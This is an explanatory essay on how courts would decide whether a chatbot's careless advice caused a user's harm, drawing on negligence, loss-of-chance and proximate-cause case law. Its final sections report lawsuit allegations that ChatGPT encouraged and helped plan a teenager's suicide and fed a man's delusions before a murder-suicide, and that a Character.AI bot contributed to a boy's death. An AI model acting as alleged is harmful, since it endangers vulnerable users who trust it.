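An average effect alone reveals little about one user. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14 points, or that one person in seven moved almost the whole length of the scale while the others didn't move at all. A few people could therefore have been strongly affected even where the average was 1 point, and the 21-point average doesn't show who changed their minds. The averages are still a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known. They also help identify what to look for in an individual case,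 such as how sure the person was beforehand and how soon they acted.

### How courts reconstruct a choice

Courts address whether advice changed someone's behaviour most directly in cases of negligent misrepresentation, where a person loses money by acting on false information that someone else gave carelessly. The claimant must show reliance, meaning that the information influenced their decision. American courts generally also require the reliance to be justifiable, so a claimant who ignored an obvious warning sign may lose the case even if the information changed their decision.

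Showing that someone read advice and was influenced by it may not be enough to show that it caused the harm. In *JEB Fasteners v Marks Bloom*, an English case from the early 1980s, a company bought a competitor after seeing accounts that overstated its value. The buyers sued the accountants and lost, because they had mainly wanted the services of the competitor's two directors and would have bought it even if they had known the true figures. A tenant who had already decided to leave a flat would have the same difficulty blaming a chatbot that wrongly said the lease had expired.

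In medical consent cases, courts ask what a patient would have decided if the doctor had disclosed a risk. In the leading American case, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a nineteen-year-old was paralysed after back surgery. His surgeon had not mentioned that the risk of paralysis was about 1 per cent. The federal appeals court in Washington adopted an objective test, based on what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with proper information. The judges were wary of asking what the patient himself would have decided, because he would answer knowing that the risk had materialised.

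English courts use a subjective test, based on what this particular patient would have done. The two tests can give different results for the man with the fever. A prudent person with his symptoms who read "go to hospital now" would go, so the objective test establishes the behavioural link. Under the subjective test, his family might lose if he had a long history of ignoring doctors. The objective test is easier to apply when the person has died, but it can make a company responsible for a choice that the AI's answer did not affect.

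*Chester v Afshar* (2004) shows how awkward the subjective test can be. A surgeon failed to warn Carole Chester that an operation on her back carried a 1 to 2 per cent risk of serious nerve damage, and she suffered that damage. The trial judge found that, if warned, she would have postponed the operation and taken further advice, but did not find that she would never have had it. If she had had the operation on another day, the risk would have been the same, and she would very probably have escaped injury. The failure to warn therefore passed the but-for test, even though it had not made the operation more dangerous. The House of Lords decided for her by three votes to two. Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, compared her to a gambler who complains that he would have come back to play roulette another week if someone had told him the odds.

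### Would the loss have happened if the advice had been true?

Lord Hoffmann had dealt with a related problem eight years earlier in a case known as SAAMCO. He gave the example of a mountaineer who is worried about his knee before a difficult climb. A doctor examines the knee carelessly and declares it fit. The mountaineer goes on the expedition and is injured in a way that has nothing to do with his knee. With correct advice, he would have stayed home and avoided the injury, yet it seems wrong to make the doctor pay for it.

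Lord Hoffmann's solution in SAAMCO was to ask whether the loss would have occurred if the information had been correct. This question keeps the doctor's advice the same and supposes that the mountaineer's knee really was fit. The mountaineer would still have gone climbing and been hurt, so the doctor is not liable. The test is easily confused with the "correct answer" baseline, which instead changes the advice to fit the facts, so that the doctor tells the mountaineer his knee is bad.

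SAAMCO was about careless property valuations. Suppose a valuer puts a building at £10 million when it is worth £7 million, and a lender advances £8 million on it. The market crashes, the borrower defaults, and the building sells for £3 million. The lender would have refused the loan if it had known the true value, so under the but-for test the valuer's mistake cost it £5 million, ignoring interest. But if the valuation had been right, the building would have been worth £3 million more. The valuer therefore owes £3 million, and the lender bears the other £2 million.

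For the man with the fever, the SAAMCO question is whether he would still have died if the answer had been right and he had only had flu that could wait until morning. He would not have died of sepsis, so his death is the kind of loss the answer put him at risk of. If a gas explosion in the flat below had killed him at four in the morning instead, the answer would still be a but-for cause of his death, because he would otherwise have been in hospital. But he would have died in the explosion even if he had only had flu, so his death would not be that kind of loss.

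The UK Supreme Court has since made this question less important, in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). Accountants had told a building society that it could use hedge accounting, which would have kept swings in the value of certain interest-rate contracts from increasing the capital its regulator required. The society bought more of the contracts because of that advice. When the advice was found to be wrong, the society had to close the contracts at a heavy loss. Its managers had judged for themselves that the contracts made commercial sense, and the lower courts had refused to make the accountants pay for the loss.

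The Supreme Court allowed the society's appeal. Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, writing for the majority, held that judges should first ask what risk the adviser's duty was meant to guard against, and then whether the loss came from that risk. The society had wanted to know whether it had enough capital under its rules to hold the contracts, and it lost money because it did not. The judges kept the SAAMCO question only as a cross-check. Each side had built an elaborate hypothetical to suit its case, and the judges warned against deciding cases that way. They also halved the damages because the society had carried out its plan too ambitiously. Hargreaves (2026), in *Case review*, writes that the judgment abandoned a rigid division between "advice" and "information" that lawyers had used for more than twenty years.

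Chatbot cases would raise the question of purpose in an unusual way, because the same chatbot may answer a narrow factual question and then guide a whole decision. Suppose a saver asks only whether a state guarantee covers a foreign-currency account, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The saver opens the account and loses money when the currency falls. A guarantee would not have prevented that loss, so the loss has nothing to do with the chatbot's mistake. If the saver had instead asked whether to open the account, and the chatbot had discussed every risk except the currency, the same loss would be much more closely related to the purpose of the advice. This assumes that the company owes its users a duty of care.

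### Was the same advice a web search away?

A company may argue that its chatbot made no difference because the user could have found the same information online. The but-for test concerns what would have happened without the advice, so this argument defeats the causal claim only if the user would have searched, found much the same thing and acted on it in the same way.

The right baseline depends on the question being asked. In negligence, the comparison is with a careful answer from the same chatbot. If a man would have called a taxi on reading "go to hospital now", it doesn't matter that a web page would have told him he had flu, because he wouldn't have gone looking for it. The web page matters if his family's complaint is that the chatbot should have refused to answer, since he might then have turned to a search engine. It matters equally to an incident database whose editors ask whether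 the harm would have happened without the AI system.

Some of the evidence favours the company. In the Oxford-led experiment, the control group used ordinary sources and chose what to do about as well as the people who used chatbots. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that tailoring AI messages to the reader, or letting the reader interact with the AI, was much more persuasive than one generic message.

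Other results suggest that a conversation is harder to resist than a page of text. Jones and colleagues found that talking to an AI assistant changed far more answers than a one-line hint with the same conclusion. People may also argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

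Families and other claimants may reply that the chatbot tailored its advice, repeated it or reassured the user. Tailoring seems to have only a small effect on how readily people follow advice. In the British trial, giving the chatbot personal details raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. But tailoring can also change the advice itself. With a search, the man could have found a web page about fever, which might have listed both flu and sepsis and warned about fast breathing. He could not have found a page that considered his own symptoms and told him his illness could wait, as the chatbot did.

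The evidence that repetition makes advice more influential is weaker. Eight weeks of quiet argument hardly changed political opinions, and students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on the assistant from the start rather than gradually coming to trust it. A claim that months of conversation wore someone down therefore needs evidence from the conversations, such as a plan that changed from week to week as the chatbot kept returning to it.

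Reassurance matters most when someone is undecided. Maier and colleagues found that 87 per cent of AI advisers affirmed what the user was doing, compared with 47 per cent of human advisers, but this had no visible effect on average donations. A comforting answer changed nothing if the man had already decided to stay in bed, but it may have stopped him from calling a taxi if he had the company's number on his screen. Reassurance can also end a search that would have turned up something better. AI advice of any kind may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy.

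The chatbot may also change how much weight people give to their other sources. In a randomised experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot said they were less inclined to follow medical advice. But a later source can undo a chatbot's influence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI systems could raise belief in conspiracy theories, but that later corrections reversed the effect. If the man had rung a nurse after the chat, been told to come in, and stayed at home anyway, it would be harder to blame the chatbot.

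### Evidence about one person's choice

Several kinds of evidence bear on what one person would have done, and all of them can mislead.

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plans stated before the advice | A text at ten o'clock saying he will sleep it off | He may have written it to calm his sister, or changed his mind as he got worse |
| Timing | He cancels a taxi a minute after the reply | He may have cancelled because he briefly felt better |
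| Other sources consulted | His browser shows a page about sepsis, opened at half past ten | Opening a page does not mean reading or believing it |
| Past conduct | He went to hospital with a milder fever two years ago | He may have had someone with him then, or a bad experience there |
| The conversation itself | He replies "good, I'll leave it till morning" | He may have been announcing a decision he had already made |
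| Later testimony | A survivor says the answer was the only reason for staying at home | The survivor knows how it ended and may be claiming compensation |

A plan the person stated before getting the advice is especially good evidence of what they would have done without it. Maier and colleagues asked people how much they meant to donate before they talked to an adviser. Judging from the figures they report, this first answer accounted for about two thirds of the variation in final donations. It was not always a good guide, since two people cut their donations by more than £70 after talking to the chatbot. A plan is better evidence if the person stated it before first discussing the subject with the chatbot, because a plan announced after weeks of discussion may itself be a result of the advice.

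Stated intentions are less useful when they come from a survey. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research, notes experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a doctor's, but the evidence was largely about what people intended to do rather than what they did. Such surveys are weak support for a company's claim that nobody takes its chatbot seriously.

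Later testimony is the most direct evidence of what the person would have done, but also the easiest to doubt. A claimant has a financial reason to say that the advice was decisive, and even an honest one may misremember how firm an earlier plan was once it has gone badly. Courts in New South Wales, Australia, ask what the particular person would have done, but a statute bars them from admitting what that person says about it after the harm, unless the statement goes against their own interest. A survivor's claim that they would have gone to hospital is therefore inadmissible, although an admission that they would have stayed in bed anyway can be used against them. Some American courts help the claimant in cases about missing warnings by presuming that the person would have heeded one.

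## What do courts do when the harm might have happened anyway?

The family of the man with the fever may only be able to show that advice like the chatbot's causes between 30 and 50 per cent of the deaths that follow it. Civil courts ordinarily decide on the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, so the claimant must show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. A claimant who shows this receives full damages, as though causation were certain, and otherwise receives nothing.

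### Full damages at 51 per cent, none at 49

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave an illustration in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). If a patient has a 51 per cent chance of survival and a doctor's carelessness reduces it to zero, the family receives full damages for the death, but if the chance was 49 per cent, the family receives nothing.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips accepted that this rule makes some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and excuses others for damage they did. He also quoted a Scottish judge who said the rule looks odd to scientists, because a court must treat something as proved if it is slightly more probable than not, while a medical expert would see the same finding as a reason to investigate further.

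In the Massachusetts example, the chance of survival before the mistake equals the probability that the mistake caused the death, but only because nobody survives the mistake. Lord Salmon described the problem that arises in other cases in *McGhee v National Coal Board*, a 1970s case about a brick worker with dermatitis. If an employer's failure to provide washing facilities raises the risk of dermatitis from 52 to 90 per cent, a court that looks only at the earlier risk will excuse the employer, because the worker would probably have fallen ill anyway. If the failure raises the risk from 48 to 60 per cent, the same court will hold the employer liable. Lord Salmon said that such results would not make sense. If the court instead counts the sick workers, and washing never causes dermatitis, the missing facilities account for 38 of every 90 cases in the first example and 12 of every 60 in the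 second, so the employer probably did not cause any particular worker's dermatitis in either example.

A court could make the same mistake about the man with the fever. Suppose a careful answer would have sent only half of the 1,000 people like him to hospital, and 140 would have died instead of 200, as in the earlier comparison with "no AI". He would probably have survived with a careful answer, but if the careless one never saves anyone, it accounts for only 60 of the 200 deaths, or 30 per cent.

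All 200 families have the same evidence, so all 200 lose, and a company that has caused 60 deaths pays for none of them. If the probability that its errors caused a death is always below the legal threshold, making its answers safer doesn't reduce the damages it pays. A hospital that turned the same 1,000 people away would cause 120 of the 200 deaths and pay for all 200.

### Paying for the lost chance

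Leslie Herskovits went to a health cooperative in Washington State in 1974 with chest pain and a cough, and its doctors gave him cough medicine. The following year an outside doctor suspected lung cancer. Surgeons removed the lung, but he died in 1977. His widow's expert estimated that he would have had a 39 per cent chance of surviving five years if the doctors had found the cancer in December 1974, and that he had a 25 per cent chance when it was found six months later. The trial judge dismissed her claim because Herskovits would probably have died anyway.

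The Supreme Court of Washington, in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983), reinstated the suit. Justice Dore's lead opinion said that the ordinary rule would give doctors a "blanket release from liability" whenever a patient had less than a 50 percent chance of survival, however bad the care. Dore would have let a jury infer from the increased risk that the delay caused the death. Justice Pearson reached the same result by defining the injury as the loss of part of the husband's chance of survival. The widow had no case if the injury was his death, but she had one under Pearson's definition because the delay had probably reduced that chance. The court later noted that no opinion in the case won five votes. Massachusetts later adopted Pearson's idea, known as loss of chance.

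The delay reduced Herskovits's chance of surviving five years from 39 per cent to 25 per cent. That is a drop of 14 percentage points, which the court also called a 36 per cent reduction because 14 is 36 per cent of 39. Neither figure is the probability that the delay caused his death. Of every 100 patients like him, 61 die within five years after a prompt diagnosis and 75 after a late one. If delay never saves anyone, 14 of those 75 deaths, about 19 per cent, are excess deaths. These figures depend on a guess, because the expert did not know how far the tumour had grown by December 1974.

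In the Massachusetts case, Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of heartburn and stomach pain since 1995 to a doctor who knew he had a raised risk of stomach cancer. The doctor did not order the tests that revealed a tumour until 1999, and Matsuyama died that October. The jury found he had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when the doctor first made the mistake, and the court upheld an award for the loss of that chance. The court kept the but-for test and the balance of probabilities, but applied them to the lost chance instead of the death. The family therefore had to prove that the doctor's mistake had probably reduced Matsuyama's chance of survival.

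To set damages, the court subtracts the patient's chance of survival after the mistake from the chance before it, and awards that percentage of the full value of the death. In its example, the full value is $600,000 and the chance of survival falls from 45 to 15 per cent, so the family receives 30 per cent, or $180,000. This undercharges the doctor if only bereaved families sue. Of 100 such patients, 85 die and their families receive a total of $15.3 million, but the mistake caused 30 of those deaths, for which the full value is $18 million. Awarding each family 30/85 of the full value, or about $212,000, would cover that amount. The court's formula is right if the injury is the lost chance of survival, but then the 15 survivors have also suffered it and should be paid too.

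In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused by three to two to allow claims for a lost chance in personal injury cases. Malcolm Gregg's doctor had told him that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was a lymphoma, and a nine-month delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 per cent. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, pointed out that a client whose solicitor misses a deadline can recover damages for a lost chance of winning in court. He thought it indefensible to refuse the same remedy to a patient who had lost a chance of staying alive.

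Lord Hoffmann replied that an illness has a definite cause even when nobody knows what it is, and that courts deal with ignorance through the burden of proof. He relied partly on *Hotson*, a 1987 case about a boy who fell out of a tree. A hospital missed his broken hip for five days, and there was a 25 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. The House of Lords held that the boy had lost no chance, because either enough blood vessels had survived the fall or they had not, and they probably had not. Lady Hale compared that case to a coin that has already landed, and accepted that in other cases the coin is still in the air. She voted against Gregg mainly because of the effect that a ruling for him would have on other injury claims. She also thought he might have recovered something for a shortened life expectancy, but his lawyers had not argued for that.

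Delayed care on a chatbot's advice resembles these cases. On the earlier figures for people who are already confused when they ask, waiting cuts the chance of survival from 55 to 40 per cent and may account for only a quarter of the deaths. If the man was already confused when he asked, his family would receive nothing under the ordinary rule, even if they could prove that he would have followed better advice. Under the Massachusetts formula, they would receive 15 per cent of full damages.

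The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice, however. It reasoned that medicine often has reliable survival figures, that patients commonly arrive with poor odds, and that doctors are better placed than patients to prevent the harm. These reasons apply fairly well to a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. The court also relied on the patient's expectation that a doctor will take every reasonable step towards the best outcome. A company can reply that it never promised its users that, but this is less convincing if it sells its chatbot as a source of medical advice.

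A family would also need to express the lost chance as a percentage. In *Robert Williams v. Franciscan Health System* (2022), a patient appealed the dismissal of his claim, and the Court of Appeals of Washington noted that he had offered no expert opinion on the percentage of the chance he had lost.

The loss of chance doctrine does little to help claimants prove the behavioural link, at least in England. Lord Hoffmann explained that claimants must prove on the balance of probabilities what they themselves would have done, but can recover for a lost chance when the outcome depended on what someone else would have done. The doctrine therefore suits legal and financial advice better than medical advice. Suppose a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for suing over a £2,000 deposit, and a claim brought in time would have had a 40 per cent chance of winning. If the company owed the tenant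 a duty of care, and the tenant would probably have sued in time, the lost chance is worth £800.

### A substantial factor

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, which sounds easier to prove than but-for causation. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Twelve-year-old Damechie Mitchell, who could not swim, drowned on a lake trip with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that the negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The trial judge had used that phrase to explain the but-for test.

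The Supreme Court thought that the phrase "proximate cause" had probably misled the jurors, who might have looked for whatever was nearest to the death in time or place. In a study it cited, 23 per cent of people misunderstood the phrase, some taking it to mean "approximate cause". The court told judges to use the substantial-factor wording instead.

The change of wording made the question clearer but seldom changes the answer, so it does little for a family that cannot show that the death would have been avoided. The court said that the new test includes the old one. CACI (2003), the state's standard civil jury instructions, has an optional sentence telling jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian cites *Mitchell* in predicting that causation will probably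 decide negligence claims over chatbots.

The word "substantial" could even help a company. The court acknowledged that some lawyers use it to argue that a but-for cause was too small to count. A company might say that its chatbot was a minor influence on someone who had been ill for months. The court disapproved of this use of the word because juries can already account for a small share of fault when they divide the damages.

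### When two causes would each have been enough

The substantial-factor test does give a different result from the but-for test when either of two causes would have produced the harm alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. Suppose the man also rang a nurse, who carelessly told him to wait. He was looking for any excuse to stay in bed, so either the nurse or the chatbot would have kept him there even if the other had told him to go to hospital. The chatbot's maker can argue that he would have stayed at home because of the nurse, and the nurse's employer can argue the same about the chatbot. Neither piece of advice passes the but-for test, yet he would have gone to hospital if both had been careful.

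In 1985, Richard Wright proposed a solution called the NESS test, which *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces back to the work of Hart, Honoré and Mackie. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. One such set includes the infection, the man's wish for an excuse and the chatbot's answer, but not the nurse's answer. Without the chatbot's answer, the other conditions in the set would not have kept him at home, so the chatbot's answer was a cause. By the same reasoning, the nurse's answer was also a cause.

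Most scholars considered this test an improvement on Hart and Honoré's account, according to *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001). *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) reports that courts increasingly accept the test once they know about it.

The NESS test can count too much as a cause. If the man had already decided to sleep it off, his decision was enough to keep him in bed. But the chatbot's answer might also have been enough, and it would then pass the test too. Some writers therefore add a separate limit on damages, which Wright discusses in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*. Under this limit, a defendant pays nothing if the same injury would have happened without any wrongdoing. The family would then lose if the man had already made up his mind, but could still recover damages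 if the chatbot and the nurse had each been careless.

However, NESS does not resolve doubts about the medicine. To decide whether a set of conditions was enough to kill him, we need to know whether prompt treatment would have worked.

### Adding to the harm or to the risk

English courts have another exception for harm that builds up. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed lung disease from silica dust, and his employer's breach of duty had caused only some of that dust. The employer was liable because its share of the dust had materially contributed to the disease. It paid for the whole disease, having never argued that it should pay for only part. In later cases about diseases that get worse with each exposure, courts have divided the damages. That approach would fit the case of an investor who loses money on twenty trades, ten of them suggested by a chatbot, but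 a single death can't be divided this way.

The courts went further in *McGhee*, where the brick worker had to cycle home covered in dust because his employer provided no showers. Doctors agreed that this added to his risk of dermatitis but could not say whether washing at work would have prevented it, and he still won. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords applied the same idea to mesothelioma, a cancer almost always caused by asbestos. Several employers had wrongly exposed each victim to asbestos. A single fibre might have started the tumour, and nobody could tell which employer it came from. Under the ordinary rule, every employer could avoid liability by blaming the others. The judges instead held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer, but thought that leaving the victims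 with nothing would be a greater injustice.

In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords noted that the judges had disagreed about how far the exception went. It made each employer liable only for its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma later that year. In *Sienkiewicz*, an employer had exposed Enid Costello to 18 per cent more asbestos than she would have breathed from the general environment. The employer had to pay full damages, even though the probability that it caused her cancer was 18 ÷ 118, or about 15 per cent, if risk rises in proportion to exposure. That is far below what the ordinary rule requires.

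*Fairchild* would suit an unusual AI case in which two chatbots gave the same careless answer and one of them certainly kept the man at home, but nobody could tell which. *Causation in personal injury after (and before) Sienkiewicz* (2018) argues that the NESS test suits such cases better than the but-for test. This is true if each answer was enough to keep him at home, or if fibres from several employers were each enough to cause the tumour. But if only one answer kept him at home, or only one fibre caused the tumour, the NESS test cannot identify which one it was.

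The doubt is usually whether the man's illness would have killed him anyway, so his case is more like *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A premature baby went blind after receiving too much oxygen because of a junior doctor's mistake, but the baby also had four other conditions that could cause blindness. The House of Lords refused to apply *McGhee*. It agreed with a judge in the court below that failing to guard against one of five possible causes is no evidence that this cause did the damage.

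### Market share

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, dealt with uncertainty about who had made a harmful product. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers blamed their cancers on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage, but could not identify which company had made the pills. By four votes to three, the court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 30 per cent of sales would pay 30 per cent of the damages in every case, including many in which it had not made the pills. Over many cases, it would pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills had caused. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that the women would receive damages without proof that any defendant had even probably injured them.

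This rule is of little use in most cases about AI advice. The account or device will usually show which chatbot the person used, and the rule does not help show that the advice made a difference. Even if the conversation has been lost, market share is a poor guide to which chatbot gave the harmful advice, because chatbots are much less alike than pills made to the same formula.

### Should everyone pay in proportion?

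A more general solution is to make defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, whether it is above or below one half. This is called proportional liability. Suppose a company's careless answers precede 200 deaths with a 30 per cent probability of causation and another 200 with a 60 per cent probability. The company has caused 180 deaths in total. If every family sues, it pays the equivalent of this many full awards:

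| Rule | Deaths at 30% | Deaths at 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Partial awards below one half, full awards above it | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Proportional liability throughout | 60 | 120 | 180 |

Proportional liability is the only rule that makes the company pay for the harm it caused in both groups. Under the ordinary rule, the company pays about the right total, but only because it pays too little for one group and too much for the other. A company whose errors all fall in the 30 per cent group would pay nothing under that rule.

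Adding loss of chance to the ordinary rule leads to the overcharge in the second row. Massachusetts has a similar arrangement. Under its model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, jurors consider the lost chance only if they decide that the negligence did not cause the death itself. Lady Hale objected to such an arrangement in *Gregg*, describing it as "heads you lose everything, tails I win something". Applying proportional liability throughout would avoid this problem, but she disliked that people with strong claims would receive less. If there were a 90 per cent chance that negligence caused a £100,000 leg injury, the claimant would receive £90,000 instead of the full amount. She also expected more complicated expert evidence and less predictable settlements.

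Proportional liability also awards the wrong amount in every case. Of the 200 families in the 30 per cent group, 140 would receive money for a death that would have happened anyway, and the other 60 would receive only 30 per cent of what they had lost. The ordinary rule gives the wrong result only for the 60. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, regard causation as a fundamental requirement of responsibility for an injury, which is a reason to object to making anyone pay for harm they probably did not cause.

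Lady Hale doubted that doctors need the threat of damages to take care, since they already want to do their best for patients. Her reasoning applies less well to a company deciding how much to spend on testing. The case for proportional liability is also stronger when one company gives similar answers to very many people, because its overpayments and underpayments then roughly cancel out, although individual families still receive too much or too little.

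The greatest practical difficulty is estimating the probability of causation. Under the ordinary rule, a court that puts it between 30 and 50 per cent can dismiss the claim without being more precise. Under proportional liability, if full damages for the man's death would be £500,000, the same range means an award of anything from £150,000 to £250,000. The court could choose the lower figure because the family has the burden of proof, but the company might then pay for much less harm than it caused.

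## Does the user's own choice relieve the AI company of responsibility?

Even if a court accepts that a careful answer would have sent the man with the fever to hospital in time to save him, the company can still argue that he chose to stay at home. He was an adult, nobody forced him to obey a chatbot, and he could have rung a doctor at any point in the night. This defence matters most in lawsuits over suicides, overdoses and shootings, where someone's own act came between the conversation and the harm.

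### Proximate cause

A defendant is not liable for every harm that passes the but-for test. Suppose the man's sister speeds to his flat in the morning because he isn't answering his phone, and knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist would have been safe if the chatbot had answered carefully, but a court would probably not make its maker pay for the injuries. Lawyers call this limit on liability proximate cause, or legal cause.

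Courts usually limit liability by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if not the details. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, they ask whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. For example, telling a seriously ill man to wait is careless because he may go untreated, so the test would not cover injuries caused by a relative's bad driving.

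An intervening act is a later human choice or event that contributes to the harm. Some intervening acts relieve the earlier actor of responsibility, and deliberate acts are more likely to do so than careless ones. Hart and Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, argued that a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain. The man with the fever acted freely but was not informed, because he believed he had flu. His decision to trust the answer is also the behavioural link in that chain. Accountants and valuers can be liable for bad advice that their clients chose to trust, so trusting bad advice does not in itself break the chain.

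An act also does not break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against it. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked. He had to pay for what a thief took, even though the thief acted freely and knew what he was doing.

### The suicide rule and its exceptions

American courts traditionally held that suicide breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's wrongdoing and the death. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in 1881 to the death of Charles Scheffer, who survived a railway collision with serious injuries, became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The court held that the proximate cause of his death was his own act, which the railway could not have been expected to foresee.

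Courts have since made exceptions. Psychiatric hospitals and jails have a special relationship with the people in their care and must take reasonable steps to prevent suicide, so they cannot use a suicide to excuse their failure to do so. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), police officers knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk and carelessly left him an opportunity to kill himself. The House of Lords held the police liable, even though a doctor had found no sign of mental illness in him, because his suicide was exactly what the officers had a duty to prevent. It halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death.

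A defendant may also be liable for causing the mental illness that led to a suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a careless defendant is liable if the injury produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have resisted. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the court required only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The test for careless defendants is hard to apply after a death, since nobody can examine how much control the person had.

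None of these exceptions clearly covers a chatbot. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court considered the suicide of a 24-year-old man whom several pastors had counselled. It held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering or seeking help. An AI company could compare its chatbot to the pastors. Families can reply that the pastors were not selling a product to millions of people and were not accused of designing one badly. Whether a chatbot is a product matters partly because the maker of a defective product can be liable without any special relationship with the buyer, although the buyer still has to prove causation.

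### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegations that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood Adam, and that by April it was helping him plan his death and approving of his plans. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned the subject 1,275 times. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

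In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. TechSpot reports that they also argued his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", because the terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025).

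These arguments address different parts of the causal claim. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bear on the but-for test with "no AI" as the baseline, since they suggest that he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. The terms of service bear on proximate cause. That argument is weak if the alleged misuse was foreseeable, and a company that flags hundreds of messages about suicide will struggle to say it never expected users to discuss it. The words "in part" also let OpenAI fall back on arguing that Adam shared the responsibility.

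Adam's parents use a different baseline, a chatbot that would not have discussed self-harm with him. The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best evidence against the parents, because they suggest that one more referral would have changed nothing. But if the parents are right about the rest of the conversations, the referrals came from a chatbot that also kept discussing his plans. The referrals don't show what Adam would have done if it had consistently refused, ended the conversation or alerted someone. The final conversations alone don't show that he would have lived if it had, so the parents need evidence that his intentions became firmer in response to what ChatGPT wrote.

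### Rulings so far

Megan Garcia brought the earliest of these cases after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida. She alleged that personalised content from a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to his decision. Her baseline was a service with adequate safeguards for children. The defendants, who included Google, relied heavily on freedom of speech when they asked the court to dismiss the case. That argument does not depend on a baseline, because it could defeat the claim even if the chatbot had caused the death.

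In 2025 the federal court in Florida dismissed part of the case but let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before a jury could consider that question. By then Character.AI had barred children from using its chatbots.

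A second federal ruling, in April 2026, concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that weeks of conversations with ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because of a parallel lawsuit in a California state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg refused because the state case would not resolve all the claims. His reason was procedural and did not concern whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

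In February 2026, the San Francisco court also coordinated twelve California state cases from several counties under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court found common questions of law and fact, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the claimants. One such question is general causation, such as whether long conversations with GPT-4o, the model in most of these cases, can worsen suicidal thoughts at all. The behavioural and outcome links will still differ between users.

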